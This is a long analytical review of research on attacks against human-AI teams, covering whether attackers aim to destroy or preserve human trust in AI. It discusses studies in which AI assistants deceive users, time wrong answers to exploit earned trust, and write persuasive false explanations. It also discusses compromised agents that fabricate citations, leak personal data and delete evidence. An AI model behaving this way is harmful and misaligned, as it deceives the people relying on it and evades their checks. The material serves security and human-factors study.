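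The researchers compared this method with four simpler strategies: never attacking, attacking at random half the time, attacking whenever the person was likely to feel confident, and attacking every time. They tested each on simulated people completing 20 tasks. When the attack cost was low, their method did about as well as attacking every time, and when it was very high, about as well as never attacking. At costs in between, it beat all four. It also had the highest return per attack at almost every cost. The paper shows the size of these gains only in graphs.

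The simulated people in the first test came from a model fitted to the participants' choices in the bird experiment. The attacker used the same type of model, which gave the method an advantage. In a second test, half the simulated people were sceptics who rarely accepted the AI's advice, and the other half were willing users who stopped accepting it mainly when it was obviously wrong. The method performed best again, but the researchers had chosen these people's habits.

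The scoring also favours the attacker by counting every rejection of the AI's answer as a gain, even when the AI was wrong. If the AI calls a gull a sparrow and the user ignores it, the attacker scores a point although the team made the right decision. A high score therefore shows that people used the AI less, but not that they made worse decisions.

### What has followed since 2023

Few researchers have studied the question. In their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with people. They also analysed how the timing of an attack affects a person working through a series of tasks with an AI.

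In the simplest case, the attacker attacks only once. If the attack comes on the first task, the person stops trusting the AI and does the remaining tasks alone, making mistakes at their own usual rate. If it comes on the last task, the person has followed the AI until then and made mistakes at the AI's usual rate. Which attack does more harm depends on whether the person or the AI is normally more accurate.

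The analyst is wrong 30% of the time and her AI 10%. If the attack always causes a mistake, then over ten tasks an early attack leads to an average of 3.7 mistakes and a late one to 1.9, compared with one if there is no attack. In their simulations, Fan and colleagues instead assumed that the person is wrong 10% of the time and the AI 20%. An early attack then leads to 1.9 mistakes, slightly fewer than the two expected with no attack, because the person stops relying on the less accurate AI. The first view therefore applies only where the AI is better than the person at the task.

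The loss also depends on how long the person stays away, and Fan and colleagues make inconsistent assumptions about this. For a single early attack, they assume that trust never returns. For two attacks, one at the start and one at the end, they assume that it recovers in between. If trust returns after a few good answers, the loss in the first view is temporary and the 14 points in the analyst's example shrink.

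Fan and colleagues also note that an attack that destroys trust ends the attacker's own influence, and in their 2026 paper they study attacks that keep trust high. Neither paper repeats the bird experiment with a group that saw no attacks. Most of the evidence from people, rather than simulations, for the first view still comes from an image classifier that offered one label at a time. People may react differently to assistants that hold conversations and act on their behalf.

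### Exhausting the person and the machine together

An attacker can make an AI less useful without making it give wrong answers. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) calls its version of this attack "dual denial of decision". It builds on sponge attacks, in which an attacker sends a model inputs that look ordinary but take far more computation than usual to process. The paper cites a demonstration in which such an input increased the response time of Microsoft's translation service from one millisecond to six seconds.

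Tag and colleagues extend the idea to people. Many systems handle clear cases and refer unclear ones to a person. In a dual denial attack, the attacker moves an input close to the boundary between two categories, so that the AI's confidence drops and it refers the case. Each referral uses up some of the person's attention. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the attacker pushes the input across the boundary, so that the AI confidently gives the wrong answer.

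Passport control is one of their examples. Automated gates let most travellers through and send the doubtful cases to an officer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 travellers an hour use the gates, the system refers 5% of them, and the officers on duty can check 20 an hour in total, which is just enough to keep up. If an attacker raises the share of doubtful cases to 15%, 60 travellers an hour need checking and the queue grows by 40 every hour. The officers are then under pressure and have less time for the traveller who deserves a closer look, even though the gates haven't let in anyone they shouldn't have.

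The damage can build up over time. Tag and colleagues cite research showing that people's performance declines significantly in tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, and they argue that tired or stressed people are easier to deceive. An attacker could therefore use the overload to make a second attack more likely to work, such as a fraudulent request that an alert person would question.

They expect one of two effects on trust. People may keep trusting a system that has become unreliable and make bad decisions, or they may stop relying on it and lose its benefits. For instance, Tag and colleagues suggest that drivers may give up on automated driving if their cars keep handing back control for no good reason. Only the second effect supports the first view.

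The proposal is a concept paper and leaves the question of how vulnerable teams are to such attacks for future research. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a similar technique called *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, in which an attacker floods a system with junk so that staff waste time correcting its results. The entry also covers AI agents that need a person's approval, where the attacker generates a stream of trivial actions for someone to review.

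### Mistrust as a military aim

Military writers have stated the first view most openly. Thompson (2021), in *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, considers how to weaken an enemy unit that works with AI. Thompson, then a Marine Corps captain, argues that such a unit's main advantage is speed. If its members don't trust the AI, they will either stop using it or check its work so closely that the advantage disappears. He concludes that efforts against such a team "should focus on undermining trust".

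Thompson distinguishes three grounds for trusting someone: we judge that they are capable, feel that they wish us well, or expect them to do what their role requires. He argues that only the first makes sense for a machine, because an AI has no goodwill or sense of duty. People nevertheless respond to a machine's manner and to what their organisation expects of them, especially when they can't tell how well the machine is performing. They answer an easier question, such as whether it seems helpful, instead of judging whether it is reliable. An outsider can therefore change how much people trust an AI without tampering with it.

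One of his examples is an AI that identifies military equipment in satellite images. An opponent who can't break into it puts out a decoy aircraft, lets the satellite photograph it, and then hides it. The opponent also spreads word that the real aircraft was in another country at the time. After this happens several times, the analysts may conclude that the AI is making mistakes, although it has correctly reported what the images appeared to show. They may then search for a fault in the AI that doesn't exist, or hand the work back to people. In the payment example, this would be like persuading the analyst to drop an AI that nobody had tampered with, so all 20 points would come from her own loss of reliance.

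Thompson sees two difficulties with this plan. The AI's good results will keep rebuilding trust, so the deception has to keep counteracting them. It also has to last as long as the attacker depends on it. He thinks making an enemy trust a secretly weakened AI can also be useful, and gives it equal attention. However, he warns that this could lead the enemy to strike civilians by mistake and escalate the conflict.

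The thesis makes its argument without testing it in an experiment, which Thompson describes as its most significant limitation. It also carries the usual notice that it doesn't represent official policy. It shows that at least one officer has worked out how such an attack might happen, but not that any military has tried it.

### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for an attack that destroyed trust involved ordinary automation rather than AI. Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The best-known account of its origins is Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (New York Times, June 2012), which cites unnamed officials and attributes the worm to the United States and Israel.

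The worm relied at first on the operators' trust. It spent weeks in the plant's control systems recording normal readings. When it changed the speed of the centrifuges, it sent the control room signals showing normal operation. One of the attack's planners said they had expected the Iranians to blame faulty parts, poor engineering or incompetence.

*Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, the Irish Times reprint of Sanger's report, says the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, heard that the Iranians had eventually become so suspicious of their instruments that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. Officials also said that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down entire groups of 164 and check them all for sabotage. Inspectors' images showed that the Iranians had removed machines that seemed to be working well.

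Sanger's account suggests that the staff lost trust before they discovered the worm, although many later summaries say it happened afterward. It places the distrust after the failures that began in 2008 and apparently before the worm became public in the summer of 2010. The staff seem to have stopped believing their instruments because centrifuges kept failing while the readings looked normal. They may not have known that anyone was attacking them.

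Both parts of the payment example appear here. Posting people in the plant was a sensible response to false readings, because the stakes were high and the staff didn't know how often the readings were wrong. Shutting down 164 machines because a few had failed added to the damage without any further action by the attackers.

It's less clear that the attackers intended the Iranians to distrust their instruments. In an interview with Michigan Public (2012), Sanger quoted an official who said the aim was "to make them feel stupid". Iranians who doubted their own competence would have had less reason to suspect their instruments. Another participant told Sanger that the original goal was simply to slow the programme down. Distrust of the instruments helped with that, but nobody in the account says it was part of the plan.

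The evidence has other weaknesses. The story about the radio reports reached Sanger at second or third hand. Officials estimated that the operation delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but outside experts doubted this. The dates don't fit together well. Sanger's sources said an attack a few weeks after the worm's exposure in 2010 knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for students of the law of war, reproduces an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security that dates the replacement of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. The institute considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the damage but said questions remained.

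### Has anyone tried to destroy trust in an AI?

MITRE's catalogue includes attacks with this aim. *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes attackers who gradually reduce an AI's performance until its owners lose confidence in it. The owners may then waste money on trying to repair the system and on doing its work by hand, as the first view predicts. A related entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, covers attackers who damage data to "reduce trust" in it.

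These entries define techniques but name no attacker who has used them to reduce trust. Lu and colleagues, Tag and colleagues, and Thompson don't name one either. The people behind the postmark-mcp connector and the planted chatbot conversations wanted emails and passwords, so they needed victims to keep trusting the tool or the advice.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such attacker exists. When an AI starts giving bad answers, users would find it hard to tell whether a saboteur is responsible or the model is handling unfamiliar data. Even if investigators found tampering, they would still need to learn what the attacker hoped to achieve. What is known of the Stuxnet attackers' intentions comes from participants who talked to a reporter years later. An attacker who wanted people to distrust an AI would have little reason to claim responsibility, because users who knew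 the failures were deliberate could stop blaming the AI and look for the intruder.

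## Second view: attackers need people to keep trusting AI

By contrast, an attacker who wants money or information needs the victim to keep trusting the AI, because the attack stops yielding either once the victim stops using it. The developer of the postmark-mcp connector, for instance, collected more emails the longer people kept using it. According to the second view, this is the normal case. An attacker can deceive the same person again if that person still trusts the AI, so a competent attacker protects that trust.

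The less likely a victim is to notice deception, the more times an attacker can expect to deceive them. Suppose the victim has the same chance of noticing each deception and stops using the AI after noticing one. If that chance is 50%, the attacker can expect two attempts, including the one the victim notices. At 10%, the attacker can expect ten, and at 2%, fifty. Halving the chance of discovery therefore benefits the attacker as much as doubling the amount stolen each time. Victims who trust the AI are less likely to notice deception, as the trusting customers were in the simulation of lying AI agents.

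An attacker who wants to stay hidden also has to keep the AI's answers consistent. Vaugrante et al. (2026), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, retrained language models to deceive people. They reasoned that a model that deceives consistently throughout a conversation gives its user few clues, so trust can survive. Their tests of this had mixed results. The retraining also often made the models more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes, which could put off a user who had noticed nothing wrong with the facts.

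### Changing only the explanation

An AI makes some mistakes without an attacker's help. Suppose the analyst's AI assistant wrongly clears an invoice and explains why in two sentences. If the reasons look weak, she may open the invoice herself. An attacker who controls the wording can make them look convincing enough that she doesn't check. In their 2026 paper, Fan and colleagues call this an adversarial explanation attack.

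In their threat model, the attacker can change only the AI's explanation, not the question, the AI's answer or the options that the user sees. The attacker might do this through the instructions that shape the explanation, the model's training, or software that rewrites the text before it reaches the screen. One of their scenarios is a medical decision tool in which a central setting controls how explanations are written. An attacker with only this access has to wait for the AI to be wrong, so someone who wants a particular forged invoice paid would need a second attack to produce the wrong answer.

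Researchers had manipulated explanations before. Fan and colleagues cite 2020 work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that misleading explanations of conventional models could fool experts, though that method relied on fixed templates. Work presented in 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used a model of user behaviour to manipulate explanations. Language models give an attacker more freedom because they can write a fresh argument for any answer.

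Fan and colleagues varied four features of an explanation.

| Feature | Plain version | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A bare statement of the answer | Step-by-step reasoning, an analogy or example, the factors behind the answer, what would have changed it, a stated level of confidence, or a new way of looking at the question |
| Evidence | The model's own general knowledge | Citations and statistics, or equations and proofs (maths and logic questions only) |
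| Tone | Neutral | Flattering or sympathetic |
| Layout | Plain text | Visual emphasis, such as bold type, bullet points or tables |

These features can be combined in 126 ways. The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote the explanations, each two to five sentences long, for multiple-choice exam questions. Smaller models then checked that each one matched its assigned style and estimated how much a reader would trust it. The researchers dropped the explanations with the lowest estimates, so participants never saw them. In a sample question about swallowing, the explanation compares part of the throat to a "smart lid" and cites a physiology textbook, including its ISBN.

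The 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 questions in random order, with the AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations arguing for the wrong answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

### The trust miscalibration gap

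The researchers measured an attack's success by the trust miscalibration gap. For a question *q* and a style of explanation *s*, this is

Δ*T*(*q*, *s*) = Eᵤ[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*ₐ)] − Eᵤ[*T*(*u*, *q*, *e*₀)],

where *T* is the rating given by user *u*, *e*ₐ is the adversarial explanation written in style *s*, *e*₀ is the benign one, and Eᵤ is the average over users. The score for a style is its average gap over all questions. If people rate a wrong answer at 4.5 and the correct answer to the same question at 5.5, the gap is −1. A gap of zero means that people trust the two equally, which is already a good result for the attacker. A positive gap means they trust the wrong answer more.

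Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust rating was 4.59 for correct answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
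| Based on general trust in AI | 3.98 | 4.03 | +0.05 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | −0.08 |
| Maths and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
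| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |

The 99% figure counts only people who relied on the explanation, so it leaves out many of the cases in which the attack failed. Someone who recognised an error from their own knowledge would usually have given that as the reason instead. If all the ratings are included, the averages are about 4.81 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones, and the ratio falls to 92%. That still favours the attacker, but the two scores are close partly because participants rated even correct answers not far above the middle of the scale.

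The type of question mattered more. People trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones on easy questions, but slightly more on questions that another language model had graded as hard. The same reversal occurred in medicine and business, where a false answer can do real damage. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to the AI when they lack confidence in their own knowledge.

The most persuasive style, with a gap of +0.91, combined step-by-step reasoning, citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Flattery and sympathy did worse than a neutral tone in most subjects. Fan and colleagues conclude that the best attacks imitate an expert.

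The finding about tone is plausible, but the ranking of styles is not very reliable. All ten of the least persuasive combinations used equations or proofs, and so did five of the ten most persuasive. Only maths and logic questions used that kind of evidence, and participants gave 826 ratings of wrong answers to those questions. That averages at most about 20 ratings for each of the 42 combinations that include equations, so a few participants could move a combination to either end of the list.

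### Who was most vulnerable

Fan and colleagues describe younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI highly as vulnerable. Their figures support this for age and education if vulnerability means failing to tell wrong answers from right ones, but less well if it means trusting wrong answers.

Participants with a master's degree trusted correct answers more than those whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, with average ratings of 4.97 and 4.63. The two groups trusted wrong answers about equally, at 4.38 and 4.37.

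The pattern is similar for age. People aged 18 to 24 rated correct answers (4.63) only slightly higher than wrong ones (4.49). People aged 55 to 64 distinguished between them more clearly, rating correct answers 5.32 and wrong ones 4.75, but they still rated wrong answers higher than any other age group did. An attacker who only needs people to believe a wrong answer would do at least as well with the older group.

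The claim about prior trust is the weakest. Participants who said beforehand that they strongly trusted AI distinguished most sharply between correct answers, which they rated 5.78, and wrong ones, which they rated 4.61. However, the number of ratings suggests that there were only about five of these participants. The larger group who "somewhat" trusted AI distinguished less sharply and rated wrong answers higher, at 4.80, so they look like better targets for an attacker.

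### Trust over forty questions

A wrong answer on one question had almost no effect on trust in the next. Participants rated correct answers about 0.37 points higher than incorrect ones, whether or not the previous answer had been correct. Over the whole session, trust declined by an estimated 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points in total. The raw averages fell a little more, from 4.9 to 4.5.

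General attitudes also changed little, even though the AI had been wrong on three questions out of four. About 62% of participants gave the same moderate answer ("somewhat trust", "neutral" or "somewhat distrust") before and after the session. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", while 11% moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust". This stability supports the second view, but the published procedure includes no step at which participants learned the correct answers, so they could lose trust only by spotting errors themselves.

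Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell sharply after repeated detection. They counted a rating of 1 to 3 as a detected attack. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detection and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. They report that it rose above 5.8 after ten benign answers in a row.

These figures probably reflect differences between people more than changes in their trust. Someone who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to give another, whatever the AI has done. Each participant saw only ten correct answers, scattered at random among 40 questions, so seeing all ten in a row was very unlikely. The benign streaks may therefore be runs of high ratings, which would show that some people rate generously.

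### An assistant that chooses when to mislead

*Learning to Lie*, posted in 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested an attacker who chooses when to give wrong answers. Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in person, in 25 teams of three students and an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, they chose a difficulty level and answered a question alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided influence among the four team members. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score.

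Each team's score was the total influence it had given to members who were right:

Score = **1**ᵀ*Ap*.

Here *A* is a table of how much influence each person (row) gave each team member (column). The list *p* has a 1 for each member who was right and a 0 for each who was wrong, and **1**ᵀ means adding up over the three people. Suppose each person gives 0.4 of their influence to the assistant and 0.2 to each human player. If the assistant and one player are right, the team scores 1.8 out of 3. If the assistant is wrong and the same player is right, it scores 0.6. The more the team trusts the assistant, the more its score drops when the assistant is wrong.

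For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time, which gave the researchers a baseline. The attack took place in the remaining 15 rounds. When the assistant was misleading the team and the most accurate player so far had a wrong answer, it repeated that answer, so the team's best player supported the same mistake.

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a later study of the same 25 teams, describes the assistant as using helpful behaviour to gain trust before exploiting it. That fits what happened, but the researchers had fixed the ten helpful rounds in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI would work out this strategy by itself.

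### Two models of trust

To choose its moments, the assistant needed to predict how each answer would affect the team's trust. The researchers tried two models. One, adapted from earlier work on trust between a person and a robot, treats trust as a quantity that depends on how often a team member has been right or wrong:

*t* ~ Beta(1 + *xS*, 1 + *yF*).

Average trust is (1 + *xS*) / (2 + *xS* + *yF*), where *S* and *F* are the numbers of successes and failures, and *x* and *y* set how strongly people react to each. The researchers allowed people to react differently to the AI than to each other, and scaled the results so that each person's influence added up to one.

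In an invented example where a failure counts twice as much as a success (*x* = 1, *y* = 2), trust is 0.64 after eight correct answers and two wrong ones. One more wrong answer lowers it to 0.56, and the assistant then needs four correct answers to regain the lost trust.

The other model was a small neural network. It used the round number, who had been right in the current round and everyone's record over the previous five rounds to predict how people would divide their influence. When the researchers tested each model on teams whose data they had held back, the network predicted the division of influence best. The psychological model did worse on this measure than assuming that everyone had equal influence, though it predicted team scores slightly better. The abstract for the ICLR version of *Learning to Lie* describes the psychological model more favorably, as one that "does not lag too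 far behind".

In each round, the attacker compared the consequences of a correct answer and a wrong one. With the psychological model, it planned to the end of the game and tried to make the team's expected score with the AI as far below its expected score without the AI as possible. With the network, it looked five rounds ahead and tried to minimise the team's score. To simplify the planning, the researchers assumed that the assistant would be right whenever all three players were right, and wrong whenever all three were wrong. The attacker therefore never planned a wrong answer to a question that all three players could answer, which is the error a team would notice most easily.

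### The damage to the teams

Teams scored lower under both attacks than predicted from their first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams facing the network-based attacker (p < 0.01) but not for the 12 facing the attacker with the psychological model (p = 0.12). The network-based attacker also did significantly more harm than the other (p < 0.05).

A better model of trust may explain that difference. But the two attackers also had different goals and looked different distances ahead, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the trust model. It also didn't include an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random times. Some of the damage must have come from the assistant being less accurate, and without that comparison the researchers can't say how much the timing added.

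Meanwhile, the teams' trust in the assistant fell, and over the 15 rounds players gave less and less influence to the options it chose. They were much worse at judging each other, and didn't learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. The researchers concluded that people come to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done significant harm. They also thought that players' readiness to suspect the AI gave the teams some protection.

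Trust fell more steeply under the network-based attacker, which did more damage. This is some evidence against a simple version of the second view, because if competent attackers protect trust, the more harmful assistant should have kept more of it.

### When to ration lies

The explanation may be that an attacker has good reason to preserve trust only if it can exploit that trust later for something worthwhile. In the trivia game, every round counted equally in the scoring formula and the game had a fixed end, so any trust left after round 25 was worthless to the attacker.

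We can use the psychological model to show this. For the assistant with a trust level of 0.64 and 15 rounds to go, we assume that the harm from each wrong answer equals the team's trust at that moment. If every round is worth the same, misleading the team every time does about 5.4 units of harm, while giving 14 correct answers and then one wrong one does only 0.8.

Suppose the last round is worth ten times as much as any other. If the assistant misleads the team in every round, trust falls to 0.21 by then, and the total harm is 7.3 units. If it stays honest until the last round, trust rises to 0.82, and a single wrong answer does 8.2 units of harm. Rationing wrong answers therefore does more harm, even though the attacker gives up 14 chances to mislead the team.

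Many frauds resemble the second case. In the simulated frauds on AI agents described earlier, the fraudster asked for a little parking money before asking for thousands of dollars. An attacker who has compromised the analyst's assistant might leave a hundred small bills alone and wait for the largest payment of the year. Having to ration lies also limits the damage, because the assistant does useful work while the attacker builds trust.

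The attacker also has to guess when the best opportunity will come. Waiting is risky because the company could replace the assistant or repair the flaw before the big payment arrives. An attacker who fears losing access soon has less reason to protect trust, much like the assistant in the last rounds of the game.

### How language models divided their trust

The researchers also asked four language models to divide the influence, to see whether they would resist the attack better than people. They couldn't show the models the trivia questions, because the answers were probably in the models' training data, so they gave each model the teams' records, the chat from each round and everyone's chosen answers.

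Over the 25 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse than the human teams, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better. All four scored significantly lower during the attack. The drop was largest for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason step by step before answering. The researchers suggest that an early error might grow as such a model reasons, but they point out that the drops were larger mainly because these two models had scored highest before the attack.

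GPT-4o-mini scored noticeably higher with the chat logs than with only the record of who had been right, so the conversations contained clues missing from the record. Giving it the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference.

The models were replaying games that people had already played, so no attacker was adapting to them. All four models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may do better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an AI referee would have saved these teams by knowing when to withdraw trust.

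### From quiz questions to real work

Both experiments used questions with a single correct answer. This matters most for the attack in *Learning to Lie*, which requires the attacker to know after every round who was right. An attacker inside a real company would seldom have that information, because the results of many decisions become clear only months later, if ever. The researchers believe that such limits make their attack largely ineffective in the real world.

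Fan and colleagues think their results are more likely to understate the danger than to overstate it, because time pressure and richer interfaces could make real users easier to mislead. But real users can also check an answer with a search engine, a colleague or the original document, so they might trust a wrong answer less. In the study, the survey software warned anyone who left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who did so more than five times. This kept participants attentive, but it also discouraged them from looking anything up.

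The participants were paid and had little stake in whether the AI's answers were right. Few had professional expertise in the subjects. A doctor using a diagnostic tool knows more and has more to lose from a wrong answer, but also has other patients waiting. These data can't show which of these differences would matter more.

The two studies also measured different things. In *Learning to Lie*, people allocated influence that determined their team's score, which is close to a measure of reliance. Participants in the explanation study only reported how much they trusted what they had read, so the study can't show whether they would have acted on it.

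Other research does little to fill these gaps. In their position paper, Fan and colleagues noted that studies of inputs designed to fool both people and AI usually test the two in parallel, assuming that a person's decision doesn't depend on what the AI said earlier. Studies that assume this can't show whether trust survives an attack.

### Where the two views meet

In both the bird experiment and the explanation study, people judged an AI most harshly on questions they could answer themselves. Lu and colleagues used such questions to drive people away from an AI. An attacker who wants to keep using the AI would do better to exploit errors that nobody on the team can spot.

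The studies also suggest that which view applies depends on what the team finds out and when. Participants in the explanation study had no way of learning that 30 of the 40 answers were wrong, and their general trust in AI hardly moved. Players in the trivia game learned the correct answer after every round and withdrew their trust within 15 rounds, even though the attacker took that trust into account when planning. *Learning to Lie* reports the same loss of trust and reliance that Lu and colleagues studied.

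Work outside the laboratory usually falls between these extremes. If the analyst pays a forged invoice, she may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money six weeks later. Until then, the second view fits, because she still trusts the assistant and the attacker can use it again. After the supplier's call, she may stop using the assistant, and the attacker will have unintentionally caused the loss of trust that the first view predicts.

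## Do people notice when an AI teammate has been compromised?

An attack can make people trust an AI less only if they notice that something is wrong. The first view therefore holds only if they notice, and the second only if they don't for as long as the attacker wants to stay. People can notice a problem without recognising an attack. If the analyst finds a summary odd, she may trust her assistant less without learning why, as the staff at Natanz apparently did with their instruments. She would have to realise that somebody had tampered with the assistant before she looked for an intruder instead of a bug.

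### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues measured both kinds of noticing in their experiment on agent-mediated deception. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), with a working email program, CVs to download and a complete set of program files. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research. About 87% used AI frequently or every day, 89% had a university degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job.

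Each participant did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants the experiment was about security, and the tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work. Each task contained an attack on the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The last column of the table shows how often participants noticed something unusual when they had seen only a general disclaimer at the start.

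| Task | What the compromised agent did | What could have given it away | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used a German spelling of "university" | The spelling | 6.3% |
| Choose the best job candidate | Credited one candidate with qualifications the CV didn't support | The CV | Shown only in a chart |
| Write a report from a depression questionnaire | Gave a dangerously high score to a patient who wasn't severely depressed | Adding up the answers | 7.3% |
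| Review an applicant's code | Misjudged its quality and security | Reading the code | 13.5% (technical professionals 9.1%) |
| Answer a question using web sources | Stopped searching and invented its citations | Following a citation | 9.8% |
| Suggest a code library | Recommended a malicious package with a name like a genuine one | The package's name | 8.1% (technical professionals 0%) |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Copied details of recent heart surgery into the flight booking | The booking form | Shown only in a chart |
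| Review and answer email | Sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the messages | Very little, after the deletion | 9.3% |
| Compare ways to travel | Added $10 to a rival company's fare | The rival's own price | 7.9% |

The rates are similar even though some clues were much easier to find than others. Anyone who read the cover letter could see the strange spelling, while the email agent had destroyed most of the evidence. This suggests that many participants never looked closely enough for the difference to matter. The medical figure is in line with the others, though the paper doesn't specify which group it comes from.

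### What 8.6% and 2.7% measure

For each task, participants reported on a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving an attack, so the measure includes vague suspicion. Participants who gave either answer then had to describe the problem, and the researchers counted the attack as correctly identified only if the description matched it.

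The paper reports that 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified one. Both figures fit the group that saw only the disclaimer, although the paper calls 2.7% a "perception rate" in one place. Its wording suggests that these are shares of people, but no whole number out of the group's 183 members gives 8.6%. The figures do work as shares of the group's 549 tasks, if participants noticed something in 47 tasks (8.6%) and described the attack correctly in 15 (2.7%). The same method reproduces the rates for the other two groups, which saw more prominent warnings and noticed more. Across all three groups, the rate of noticing was 14.1%.

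In the disclaimer group, people who sensed a problem could say what it was only about a third of the time. If a victim stops using the agent after noticing something, an attacker could expect about 12 attempts at a noticing rate of 8.6%. If the victim stops only after working out what happened, the attacker could expect 37.

People differed more than those averages show. Li and colleagues classed 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack, apparently in at least one of their three tasks. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to notice, the number would have been about 107. Some people must have noticed repeatedly while others noticed nothing, so an attacker could expect to go undetected for longer than average with most victims.

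The study has no comparison group that used the agents without an attack. In 32 of the 47 tasks where people in the disclaimer group noticed something, their description didn't match the attack. Some of them may have been reacting to ordinary flaws in the agent's work, in which case fewer than 8.6% of the attacks had effects that people noticed. The rates may also be too high because, after being asked what they noticed, participants are told in the sample questionnaire that a hidden element had altered one of the letters. Anyone who read this before answering the questions about the next task had a reason to be more suspicious when looking back on it. The paper also doesn't explain why the method section describes random groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while the results are for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

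### Experts and sceptics

Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants. In the disclaimer group they noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, and their rate was also lower in the other two groups. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They think experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent reached it honestly.

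The evidence for this paradox is thin. The percentages correspond to 14 of 207 tasks for the professionals and 33 of 342 for the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. No professional noticed the malicious code library, but only 8.1% of the other participants did, which fits three people out of 37. These others weren't novices, because the researchers steered the coding tasks towards people with relevant experience. It's safer to say that technical expertise gave no visible protection. The evidence is stronger for education, since people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks and people with less education in 10.7% (p = 0.003).

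Scepticism about AI seems to have helped people notice attacks. Participants who noticed one had rated their trust in AI at 3.68 out of 5 before the experiment, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed nothing. Those who noticed were also more likely to have experienced or heard of problems with AI (81% against 65%). But in another analysis, which seems to cover only the disclaimer group, people with lower and higher initial trust noticed attacks about equally often (8.2% and 8.3%). People who said they often double-checked AI, or felt confident of spotting its mistakes, were no more likely to notice than the rest.

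What people did during a task mattered more. Participants who said they had relied mainly on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, which implies a rate of about 11% for the rest. Those who had little trust in the agent's work on a task noticed something 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those with more trust. However, participants answered all these questions after the task, and someone who had just spotted an error would naturally report low trust and say they had used their own judgement. A single questionnaire at the end can't show whether trust makes people less observant or noticing a problem reduces their trust in the AI.

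### Six ways to miss an attack

Li and colleagues also describe six patterns of thinking that led participants to miss attacks. Three concern how much people check. In task-focused tunnelling, they concentrate so hard on finishing that they have no attention left for anything else. Only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer. In partial verification, they check the agent's first few results and accept the others if those look right. In vigilance degradation, good experiences gradually make them less careful. One teacher used to think AI needed checking two or three times, but decided after the experiment that "this was just fine."

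The other three patterns concern how people judge the agent. In utility override, they see a security risk but accept it because the agent is so useful. In algorithmic adherence, they assume that an agent which performs well must also be safe. In transparency preference, they take a warning as a sign that the system is well made, and trust it more. Participants who had missed the attack often said they trusted AI more after the experiment than before, especially if they had seen the more prominent warnings. This supports the second view, but the experiment had no attack-free group to show how much their trust would have risen anyway.

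The researchers argue that the patterns reinforce each other. A useful agent leads people to check less, a run of apparent successes then increases their trust, and they eventually hand over their judgement completely. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with remarks from participants and doesn't follow anyone through the whole sequence. A 40-minute session is also too short to show vigilance gradually declining.

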